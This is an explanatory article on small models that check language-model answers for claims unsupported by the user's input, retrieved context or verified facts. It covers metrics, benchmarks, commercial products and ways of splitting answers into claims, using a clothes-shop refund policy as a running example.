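# Small models that fact-check language model outputs against context and verified facts

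## What a fact-checking guardrail does

A fact-checking guardrail is software that compares a large language model's output with a reference text and flags statements the text does not support. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can produce fluent statements that have no basis in its sources, which researchers call hallucinations. Many fact-checking guardrails use a second, smaller model, called the checker, to judge the answers written by the first, called the generating model.

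### From question to verdict

For example, a clothes shop might have a chat assistant on its website and a policy with one line on refunds: "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase, except on sale items." A customer asks whether she can get her money back on a jacket she bought last week. The assistant's software searches the shop's documents, finds the policy and passes it to the generating model along with her question. Documents supplied this way are called the model's context, and fetching documents to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model answers, "Yes, you can return any item for a refund within 30 days."

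Before the customer sees this answer, the guardrail extracts the claim, meaning a statement that someone could check on its own. Here the whole sentence is one claim, that any item qualifies for a refund within 30 days. The checker receives the policy and the claim and decides whether the policy entails the claim, meaning that if the policy is true, the claim must be true too. The 30-day limit is correct, but the policy doesn't entail the claim because "any item" includes sale items, which the policy excludes. If the customer bought the jacket on sale, the answer would lead them to expect a refund that the shop won't give.

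The checker is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind a widely used family of small checkers, defines it as a function that takes a document and a claim and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. The model produces a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a claim passes, which is 0.5 by default in the paper. If the refund claim scores 0.08, the guardrail flags it, and the software can withhold the answer or try to repair it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offers a version that replaces any response that scores too low with a preset message.

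An "unsupported" claim may either contradict the source or go beyond it. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, illustrate both with a short news item in which Apple's shares hit a record high after strong international sales. A claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the item. A claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise goes beyond it, because the item mentions neither the phone nor those markets. The refund answer is a contradiction, at least for sale items. Bergeron and colleagues train their checker to give both kinds of claim the same label, and *MiniCheck* also drops the separate class for contradictions, which are rare in its test data. One label is enough to stop an answer, but a person who has to correct it would probably want to know which problem it has.

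### Supported is not the same as true

The verdict depends only on whether the source text supports the claim, so the checker can flag a true claim or pass a false one. Suppose the assistant adds that customers can exchange sale items for another size. The shop's staff do this every day, so the statement is true, but the checker should flag it because the policy doesn't mention exchanges. Now suppose that the shop cut its refund period to 14 days last month and nobody replaced the old page in the document store. The checker would pass the false claim that a full-price jacket qualifies for a refund within 30 days, because it follows from the stored policy.

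Researchers in this field adopt that convention deliberately. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, count a claim as unsupported if it happens to be true but does not follow from the document. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) explains why with an example similar to the shop's, in which a user asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the answer should come from the current product documents. What the model learned in training is a poor guide, even when it turns out to be right. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which accompanies LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for checkers, uses the term "grounded factuality" for whether a claim is supported by the given documents, and leaves aside whether a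 model answers correctly from memory.

The convention makes the operator responsible for keeping the reference correct. A checker of this type, however accurate, cannot detect that the shop's page is out of date, because it checks outputs against that page.

The verdict also doesn't measure whether a text is harmful. Amazon's guardrail product has separate checks for harm and for factual support. Gupta (2024), in *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, lists four older policies in the product: denied topics, content filters, sensitive-information filters and word filters. Amazon later added the grounding check as a fifth. A content filter can check the answer alone for insults or dangerous instructions. The refund answer contains neither, so it would pass. The grounding check also needs a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual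 grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. It uses the question for a second test, relevance, which would catch a reply that is fully supported by the policy but useless to the user. An example is "Refunds are not available on sale items" in reply to somebody asking about opening hours.

### Why supplying the source does not prevent the error

A language model that has a policy in its context often states the policy correctly. But even with relevant context, language models "still frequently introduce unsupported information or contradictions", according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). *MiniCheck* describes one way this happens, in which the model takes details that are each in the source and combines them into a claim the source doesn't support.

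The best-known ongoing measurement of hallucination comes from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. For its leaderboard, Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks it to summarise each one briefly, using only the information in the passage and inferring nothing. A detection model called HHEM then scores every summary between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals to summarise do not count against a model, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

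*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic hallucinated in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries on Vectara's table of 22 October 2026. Hallucination rates have not reliably fallen as models have become more capable. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four of the newest models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

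These rates do not apply directly to the shop. They are shares of summaries, and a summary holds several claims, so the share of faulty claims is presumably lower. The shop's one-line refund policy is also a much easier source than the articles, which run up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Vectara finds higher rates on longer and more technical articles.

HHEM is itself a small checker, of the same general type as the one guarding the shop's assistant, and its mistakes affect every figure in the table. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still show a hallucination rate of 3 percent. Tamber and colleagues, who describe the leaderboard as Vectara's own work, say they built a second leaderboard because of the limitations of current detection methods. On theirs, a large language model judges the summaries using human-annotated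 examples. The October table is therefore decent evidence that current models still hallucinate, but weaker evidence about which of two neighbouring models is more faithful.

### Four outcomes and two measures

Since checkers make mistakes, anyone who uses one needs a way to count them. A claim is either supported or unsupported, the checker either passes it or flags it, and so each check ends in one of four ways. Do Rosario and Atef supply a real case. They took 495 claims that human annotators had already labelled, 297 of them supported and 198 unsupported, and gave all of them to two systems. One was Jev, an inexpensive decision model, which returns a choice from a fixed list with a probability and writes no text. The other was GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. Their published rates work out to these counts:

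| Outcome | Effect on the user | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claim kept | Sound answer arrives | 243 | 218 |
| Supported claim flagged | False alarm | 54 | 79 |
| Unsupported claim caught | Error stopped | 152 | 170 |
| Unsupported claim passed | Error arrives with approval | 46 | 28 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Jev kept 243 of 297 supported claims (81.8 percent) and caught 152 of 198 unsupported claims (76.8 percent), for a balanced accuracy of 79.3 percent. Astra kept 73.4 percent and caught 85.9 percent, for a balanced accuracy of 79.6 percent.

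The false-verification rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, or 100 percent minus the share it catches. Jev passed 46 of 198 (23.2 percent) and Astra passed 28 (14.1 percent). The shop would have to honour or retract these promises. The rate has a separate column because balanced accuracy, as an average, hides this difference. Jev passed 18 more unsupported claims than Astra, but Astra raised 25 more false alarms, so their balanced accuracies are only a third of a point apart.

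Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is simpler than balanced accuracy but badly misleading when one class is rare. Hobbs and Hinson count 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones in the test portion of RAGTruth, a collection of answers from RAG systems that forms the largest part of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. A checker that passed every claim would be right 92 percent of the time without catching any errors. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

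Published scores are comparable only if they were calculated using the same method. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of the benchmark's eleven datasets and takes the plain mean. Scored this way, the same Jev verdicts that give 79.3 percent in the table above give 73.3 percent. The table pools all the claims, so the share of supported claims kept reflects mainly the datasets with many supported claims, and the share of unsupported claims caught reflects mainly those with many unsupported claims. The leaderboard gives both shares equal weight in every dataset, even if the dataset has few claims of one kind.

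An operator can't tell from either measure how often a flag is correct, because that also depends on how common errors are. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checking system that combines several models. On RAGTruth, it keeps 84.9 percent of the supported claims and catches 90.8 percent of the unsupported ones. But it raises about 2,280 false alarms and about 1,150 correct ones, so about two in three flags fall on supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms take up an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones.

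### Why a weaker model might be enough

A small model may be able to correct a large one because checking a reply may be easier than writing it. The generating model had to work out what the customer wanted, pick the relevant line from the search results, and compose a reply. Where the documents didn't cover the question, it could draw on its memory of other shops' policies, which might be wrong. The checker is given the policy and the claim, and makes one yes-or-no decision about whether the policy supports the claim. It doesn't have to recall any facts about refunds or write anything. If that makes checking easier, much of a frontier model's size may be unnecessary for it. An answer may also contain many sentences, and LLM-AggreFact argues that a checker which has to run on each of them should be small and cheap.

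*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended math problems, offers some evidence for its hopeful conclusion that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own solutions step by step, while human annotators marked which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

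The result is weaker than it looks. Each model checked its own work, so the experiment compares one model's performance on two tasks and doesn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. The baseline is also lenient. A judge that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were correct, so beating that score shows some skill at spotting errors, but not necessarily much. Finally, the solutions came with no reference text to check them against.

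*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that verifying an answer is not always easier than producing one. Some false claims are easy to detect because they break the rules of arithmetic or conflict with cited evidence, but detecting others takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. A fact-checking guardrail mostly handles the easier kind because it always has evidence to check against, which is a better reason for optimism than the mathematics results.

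Some claims are hard to check even when the evidence is available. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a broadcast transcript in which one speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems for matters outside their control. A second speaker accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. A model summarised this as experts disagreeing with the airlines, without distinguishing between the two excuses. To catch the error, a checker has to connect the two speakers' remarks and detect that the second speaker accepts one of the excuses. A similar case could arise in the shop if the assistant promises a refund on a "clearance" jacket. The checker would have to treat clearance goods as sale goods, although the policy does not contain the word "clearance".

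The claim that reading is easier than answering is a testable hypothesis. If it is true, a checker many times smaller than a frontier model should separate supported from unsupported claims about as well as the frontier model when both are given the same reference and claims. If small checkers do much worse on claims that require combining information from distant passages or knowing a field's vocabulary, the hypothesis holds only for simple references such as a refund policy.

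## Choosing what to check against: the user's input, the supplied context or verified facts

The reference determines which errors a checker can find. The clothes shop could compare its assistant's answers with what the customer wrote, with the documents the software passed to the generating model, or with a separate record that the shop keeps and has decided to trust. One small model can make all these comparisons, because each tests whether one text entails another.

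### The user's input

An input check takes the statements in an answer that repeat something the user said, such as names, dates, amounts and conditions, and tests whether the user's message supports them. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought a jacket in the sale on 3 May. Can I return it?" and the reply begins, "As you bought your jacket at full price on 13 May". The reply gets both the price and the date wrong. Checking it against the refund policy can't catch either error because the policy contains nothing about her purchase, but checking it against her message can.

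If the user pastes in a text and asks for a summary, that text is the only reference, and every claim in the summary should follow from it. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a checking service on its Azure cloud, gives examples of errors. In one, the source names a patient as Jane and the summary calls her Kevin. In another, the summary changes version 2.2 of a product to version 2.1. Readers can easily miss such errors because the rest of the sentence is fine.

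Outside summarisation, most of a useful answer is new information, so checking the whole reply against the user's message would flag nearly everything. The operator has to pick out the statements about the user and check only those. The user may also be mistaken. If the customer wrongly says that the shop gives her 60 days, the reply "You have 60 days" follows from her message but is false. Her message is reasonable evidence of what she bought, but no evidence of what the shop promises.

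The input also contains the question, which the relevance test uses. AWS's version of this test is fairly coarse because it processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is relevant.

A relevant, supported answer can still fail to address a condition in the question. "You can return full-price items within 30 days" is on topic for the customer with the sale jacket, and the old policy supports it. But it doesn't cover sale items, so she may well conclude she will get her money back. Checking each claim separately doesn't detect this omission.

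### The supplied context

A context check compares the output with the documents that the generating model received along with the question. It is the usual choice for RAG, and it catches both invention and distortion. AWS gives a banking example of a distortion that would be easy to overlook. The source lists 23.99 percent as the charge for late credit card payments, but the assistant presents it as the card's transaction charge.

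The reference has to contain everything that the model could legitimately use. For a full-price jacket bought on 3 May, the statement "Your refund period ends on 2 June" depends on both the date in the customer's message and the 30-day rule in the policy, so a checker given only the policy will raise a false alarm. Leaving out today's date, earlier turns of the conversation or results from an order database can cause the same error. AWS combines all the sources in a request and evaluates them together. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service in which each piece of reference text can also carry attributes such as its author or title. If the text "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" has Wikipedia as its author, a claim that attributes the statement to Wikipedia counts as grounded, while one that attributes it to the Government of Ontario scores lower.

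Operators also have to decide how much inference to allow. AWS offers its check in two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier accepts responses that include reasoning. The 2 June answer requires a small calculation, so the Classic tier might give it a lower score even if the reference includes both texts.

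The main weakness of a context check is that the checker and the generating model use the same documents. If the search mistakenly fetched the policy for the shop's outlet stores, the model would answer from the wrong policy and the checker would pass the answer. An out-of-date page has the same effect. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current, and to take product names and version numbers directly from release notes or official documentation.

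### Verified facts and retrieve-then-verify

A verified-facts check brings in a source from outside the conversation. Suppose that the shop's legal team keeps the approved terms in a separate store, where the refund period is now 14 days. The assistant has received the old page and tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a full-price coat. The usual method, retrieve-then-verify, has four steps:

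1. The software turns the claim into a search query, such as "refund period for full-price items".
2. It searches the approved store and fetches the closest passages, including "Refunds are available within 14 days of purchase, except on sale items."
3. The checker compares the claim with the passages and finds that they don't support 30 days.
4. The software combines the verdicts on all the claims into a decision about the answer.

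The context check passes this answer and the verified-facts check rejects it. The second check catches the error only because somebody maintains the store of approved facts separately from the shop's web pages. If the store were a nightly copy of those pages, it would contain the same error.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set much of the pattern for this method. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. Their guidelines were strict about outside knowledge, so the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships.

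Their baseline system fetched the five Wikipedia pages closest in wording to the claim, selected five sentences from them and gave these to an entailment model. It chose the right label for 50.91 percent of the test claims, where guessing would score about 33 percent. It got both the label and the evidence right for only 31.87 percent. When the researchers supplied the correct sentences, the same entailment model labeled 80.82 percent of the claims in a development set correctly, so judging the evidence was much easier than finding it.

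In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied the method to biographies written by language models. They broke each biography into short facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that fetches passages and prompts a language model to label each fact true or false.

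Running the automatic check with and without the passages shows how much the reference contributes. Human annotators found support for 42.5 percent of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT, judging from memory, estimated 82.1 percent. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6 percent. The effect was much smaller for biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, where ChatGPT's estimate from memory was already within about three points of the human figure. These figures are averages over many facts, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, so they are weak evidence of how accurate individual verdicts are.

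The share of supported facts is useful for ranking models but risky for deciding whether to send an answer. An answer with nine sound claims and one false promise of a refund scores 0.9. A guardrail can use the lowest claim score instead, so that one bad claim is enough to stop the answer. The share also does not measure omissions. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession.

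### From Wikipedia to web search

Later systems replaced Wikipedia with the web. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a large language model to break an answer into facts, write search queries for each one and judge the results, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). Checking one claim can take 13 calls to models and search engines. VeriScore checks only claims that a reliable source could settle, and leaves out opinions, advice and personal experiences.

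*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 more calls to verify them, which takes about 100 seconds in total. The paper's replacement method searches once per sentence and joins the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. A trained model with 8 billion parameters then lists and labels the claims in a single pass. The paper reports an average speed-up of 6.6 times, although its mean times of 104 and 23 seconds imply about 4.5 times. Searching takes more than half of the 23 seconds, so the method is still too slow for most live chats.

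*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of similar size to control the searching as well. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence in a group is low or medium, and keeps short notes on the results for later claims. Zheng and colleagues re-ran the earlier systems for comparison. The table gives average searches per answer over two test sets and the false-verification rate on the human-annotated set.

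| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | none | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% |

More searching did not produce better verdicts. SAFE made the most searches and passed more unsupported claims than Claude Opus 4.8 did without searching. The two trained 8-billion-parameter models passed the smallest shares of unsupported claims, but still more than a third. The comparison is somewhat rough because the systems split answers into claims differently, and the scoring covers only claims worded roughly like a human-annotated one. EAVer leads VeriFastScore by less than half a point, so its main advantage is that it needs about a fifth of the searches.

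Skipping a search has a drawback that these figures don't measure. When EAVer has high confidence about a group of claims, it judges them from what the model learned in training, with no reference. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a similar shortcut that labels claims without a search when confidence is at least 0.995. This may be acceptable for the date of a famous battle, but it is a poor idea for a shop's refund period, because the model might assign high confidence to a policy that is common elsewhere.

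### When the search fails

If the search misses the right passage, a true claim looks unsupported. Suppose the assistant correctly says that the shop doesn't refund gift cards. This rule is in the gift-card terms, but the search returns only the general refund policy. The checker flags the claim, which is the right verdict for the text it received, but the operator sees the same result as for a rule the assistant made up.

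Failure to retrieve the right evidence was the most common problem in FEVER. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's failures and found that it had retrieved no correct evidence in 58.27 percent of them. The entailment model misjudged suitable evidence in only 13.84 percent. Human checkers can also miss the right evidence. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three had been mislabeled. In one case, the annotator had looked for a man's newspaper job on his own Wikipedia page, but the information was on the newspaper's page.

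A large document store makes the right passage harder to find. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that searches the operator's files and reports tests on 300 statements about three companies. With GPT-4.1 mini as the checker and a threshold that caught 80 percent of the bad statements, 85 percent of flags were correct when the store held 1 megabyte of documents. That share fell to 72 percent at 105 megabytes, most of it other financial documents. GPT-5 showed no decline, although its flags were correct less often than GPT-4.1 mini's on the smaller store. OpenAI recommends concise, authoritative sources over large and noisy collections.

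The wording of the query also affects which pages a search finds. Rajendhran and colleagues searched the web once with whole sentences and once with the claims extracted from them. Only 17 percent of the pages found with the claims also appeared in the sentence searches. They also found that a search can return passages for and against the same claim, which makes the verdict unstable. Some pages on the open web may also be deliberately false.

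Operators can reduce the damage by keeping FEVER's distinction between "refuted" and "not enough information". A passage that gives 14 days is a reason to reject a claim of 30 days. If no passage mentions gift cards, it makes sense to search again with different wording, and perhaps to have a person look at the store. Most small checkers have only two labels and can't make this distinction, so the software would need a separate test of whether the passages are about the right subject.

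### Tables and formal rules

Some facts are better kept in a table than in prose. If a claim concerns one value in one record, such as a price, a stock level or the date of an order, the software can extract the value, look up the record and compare the two. This comparison needs no score or threshold, and it always distinguishes 14 from 30. Extraction can still go wrong, for example if the software looks up the wrong product or compares a price with tax to one without.

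General claims often need both tables and text. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, includes claims whose evidence is in table cells, in sentences or in both. Its baseline system did better when it retrieved both kinds of evidence than when it retrieved only one, but it scored only 0.18. A lookup is reliable when the operator knows in advance which table and column to use, but a system that checks general claims against Wikipedia must first search all its tables for the right cell.

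Refund eligibility depends on several conditions at once, so it suits a formal rule check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes such a check. The operator uploads a policy, a language model converts it into logical rules with named variables, and the operator reviews and tests the rules. For each answer, a language model translates the text into values for the variables, and the software proves whether these values are consistent with the rules.

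The shop would need variables for the days since purchase, whether the item was on sale, and whether a refund is due. Its rule is that a refund is due only if the item was not on sale and was bought no more than 14 days ago. Promising a refund on a sale jacket bought five days ago contradicts the rule. The reply "You bought it five days ago, so you can have a refund" is consistent with the rule only if the jacket was full price. The service can report that unstated assumption, and the assistant can ask the customer about it. An entailment model might well flag the same reply, but its low score wouldn't identify the missing condition.

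The proof covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. A language model translates the text into variables and can make mistakes. If confidence in the translation is below a threshold, the service returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. The check works in US English only, takes source documents of up to 50,000 characters and can't process an answer while the model is still generating it. AWS advises against using the method for subjective decisions that need human judgment. The method is most useful where conditions interact and the operator must show why an answer was right, as with insurance eligibility or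 mortgage approvals.

### What existing products accept and return

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell checking as a hosted service. OpenAI and NVIDIA publish software libraries that operators build into their own applications. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* covers NeMo Guardrails, which can check outputs with a general language model, a small scoring model called AlignScore, or Lynx, a model trained to detect hallucinations, with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

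| Product | Reference it accepts | What it returns | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock contextual grounding | Source text and the user's question | Separate grounding and relevance scores for the response | Source 100,000 characters, question 1,000, response 5,000; Classic tier in English, French and Spanish, Standard tier in more languages |
| Azure groundedness detection | Source texts, with the question for question-answering tasks | Grounded or ungrounded; optional explanation and corrected text | Built for English; length limits depend on the mode |
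| Google check grounding | Up to 200 pieces of text, with attributes | Support score for the answer, citations for claims, optional score per claim | 10,000 characters per piece; answer 4,096 tokens, counted as words and full stops |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Passages retrieved for the question | Score from 0 to 1; the example configuration blocks below 0.5 | None stated; depends on the chosen model |
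| OpenAI Guardrails | A store of the operator's documents, which it searches | Flag and confidence; optional reasoning and list of faulty statements | None stated for length or language |

Of the five checks, only OpenAI's does its own searching, so it is the closest to retrieve-then-verify. The others check whatever text they receive, but an operator can still use them for verified facts by searching the approved store first and sending the results as the source. The extra search takes time. OpenAI reports a median of about seven seconds with its default model, while Google reports under half a second for checking text the operator has already supplied.

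Similar-looking scores have different meanings. AWS and OpenAI both suggest a starting threshold of 0.7, but AWS's score measures how well an answer is supported, while OpenAI's measures confidence that something is wrong. Raising the threshold therefore blocks more answers in AWS's product and flags fewer in OpenAI's. Google's overall score roughly tracks the share of supported sentences. In Google's example, an answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast scores 0.54. The same error in a ten-sentence answer would presumably leave a score of around 0.9, so turning on the scores for individual claims is a better way to catch single errors.

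The products also differ when the check itself breaks down. If a model in NeMo Guardrails runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict, the library returns 0.0 and blocks the answer. If the model behind OpenAI's check produces malformed output, OpenAI's library reports the answer as not flagged. A shop relying on this result would send the customer an unchecked answer unless its software also looked for the accompanying error message.

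When there are no documents, NeMo Guardrails can fall back on asking the generating model the same question again, twice by default, and testing whether the original answer agrees with the new ones. This can catch a guess that changes from one attempt to the next, but not an error the model repeats every time, such as a 30-day refund period it learned from other shops.

An operator can check different parts of an output against different references. The shop could check the customer's details against her message, the explanation against the retrieved pages, and the refund period against the approved terms or a single table entry. The table below compares the options.

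| Reference | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | Altered names, dates, amounts and conditions; unfaithful summaries; with a relevance test, replies to a different question | False statements by the user; anything the user didn't mention |
| Supplied context | Invented details; distorted or wrongly combined statements | Outdated or wrong documents; important omissions |
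| Verified documents | Errors that came from the supplied context, such as the old 30-day period | Errors in the trusted source; also flags true claims when the search fails |
| Table lookup | Wrong values for prices, dates, stock and similar records | Claims that don't correspond to a field; values matched to the wrong record |
| Formal rules | Broken conditions; unstated assumptions | Anything without a variable; mistakes in translating text into logic |

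## Splitting an answer into claims and matching each to evidence

An operator also has to decide how much of an answer the checker should judge at once. Suppose the shop's assistant writes: "Thanks for getting in touch! You can return full-price items within 30 days. Sale items are different. They don't qualify for refunds, but you can exchange them." The checker could judge this reply as a whole, sentence by sentence, or as atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. The last sentence contains two atomic facts, and the shop's one-line policy supports only the one about refunds.

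Checking the whole reply takes one comparison, but a single error can get lost among correct statements. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. Given the full article and summary, an entailment model assigned a 0.91 probability that the article supported the summary. When the same model compared individual sentences, the summary's last sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence in the article.

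The sentence is a sensible default unit to check, because simple software can find where sentences end and a flag then points to a particular place in the answer. Atomic facts locate an error more precisely, but it's hard to know when to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further, into claims as basic as "California exists".

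Splitting an answer into atomic facts also requires a model, which can make mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims. A small splitter did worse in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which inspected the splitter's output for 50 medical answers. The splitter divided the text too finely in 12 cases, left facts joined in eight, and invented claims in three. The paper notes that its checker flags the invented claims as unsupported. In a guardrail, that flag is a false alarm because the answer never made the claim.

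### Sentences that need no check

A checker given "Thanks for getting in touch!" would probably flag it, because nothing in the policy supports it. Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and only 63 percent of the sentences in their final sample contained a factual claim. Without a filter, the rest could all cause false alarms.

Their own method, Claimify, gives a language model each sentence with the question and some surrounding text. The model can drop the sentence, keep it, or rewrite it to remove unverifiable parts, such as opinions. The table compares Claimify with three other methods, all using GPT-4o on the same sentences.

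| Method | Sentences with a claim that it kept | Sentences without a claim that it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |

A guardrail should lean towards checking sentences, because any error in a claim it skips reaches the customer, while checking a greeting causes at worst a false alarm. VeriScore would skip about a third of the sentences that need checking.

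Grammar is a poor guide to which sentences contain claims that need checking. Factcheck-GPT, another method in the comparison, classifies questions and imperatives as non-claims. But "Bring the sale jacket back by Friday for a full refund" is an imperative that contains a promise, and customer-service replies contain many such sentences.

### Sentences that begin with "it" or "they"

A checker that reads "They don't qualify for refunds" alone can't tell what "they" refers to. The usual remedy is decontextualisation, which *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines as rewriting a sentence so that readers can interpret it out of context, while preserving its meaning. If "they" refers to sale items, the sentence becomes "Sale items don't qualify for refunds."

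The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Read the sentence alone and mark the words that point elsewhere, such as "they", "this offer" or "the other shop". *TriQua* (2026) calls this a "naive reader" scan.
2. Look for what each word refers to in the question and the earlier sentences.
3. Put the answer into the sentence and change as little else as possible, as the prompts in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) ask.

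The second step can fail when a reference is unclear, as it may be if the reply mentions both sale items and gift cards before "they". *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) leaves such a sentence unchanged. Claimify sets it aside unless a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning. Setting it aside avoids inventing a claim, but a guardrail shouldn't then treat the sentence as having passed. The guardrail could ask the generating model to rephrase it.

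A sentence can also lose context without containing a pronoun. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out electric vehicles, so a search may find him opposing regulation of healthcare. They tested whether adding the missing context changed the verdict. With Google as the search engine, it did for 11.5 to 13.0 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. Some of those changes may be due to different search results.

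Rewriting claims seems to matter less when the reference is already fixed. *MiniCheck* tested it on seven datasets, where GPT-4 changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims. Average balanced accuracy stayed the same when GPT-4 was the checker and fell by 0.6 points for MiniCheck-FT5, the paper's best small model. A checker can usually infer what "they" means from a document about sale items, but a search engine given only the query "They don't qualify for refunds" has much less context.

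### Combining the scores

Once the claims are ready, the software compares each one with each document. Let s(D, c) be the checker's score for claim c against document D, and let t be the threshold. With m documents, the score for a claim is

S(c) = max[s(D₁, c), s(D₂, c), …, s(Dₘ, c)]

and the claim passes if S(c) > t. In other words, one supporting document is enough. An answer with n claims passes only if every claim does:

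min[S(c₁), S(c₂), …, S(cₙ)] > t

If the software splits sentences into atomic facts, the second rule also applies within a sentence, which passes only if all its facts do.

Long documents need an extra step because many small models can read only a limited amount of text at once, or become less accurate as it grows. SummaC cuts both texts into sentences and scores every pair. These are the scores for the summary whose third sentence is unsupported:

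| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest score from each column, which gives 0.67. One mistaken high score can determine a column's maximum, so a second version relies less on it. This version sorts each column's scores into 50 bins and uses learned weights to turn the counts into a score for that summary sentence. This raised balanced accuracy on the paper's benchmark from 72.1 to 74.4 percent, but made it harder to trace a score to a particular sentence in the source.

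AlignScore splits the source into larger chunks, of about 350 tokens each, and the answer into sentences. It then takes the best chunk score for each sentence and averages those scores (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*).

Both methods end with an average, which can hide a single error, as the share of supported facts can. At a threshold of 0.5, the summary above would pass with an average of 0.67, even though the lowest of its three sentence scores is 0.04.

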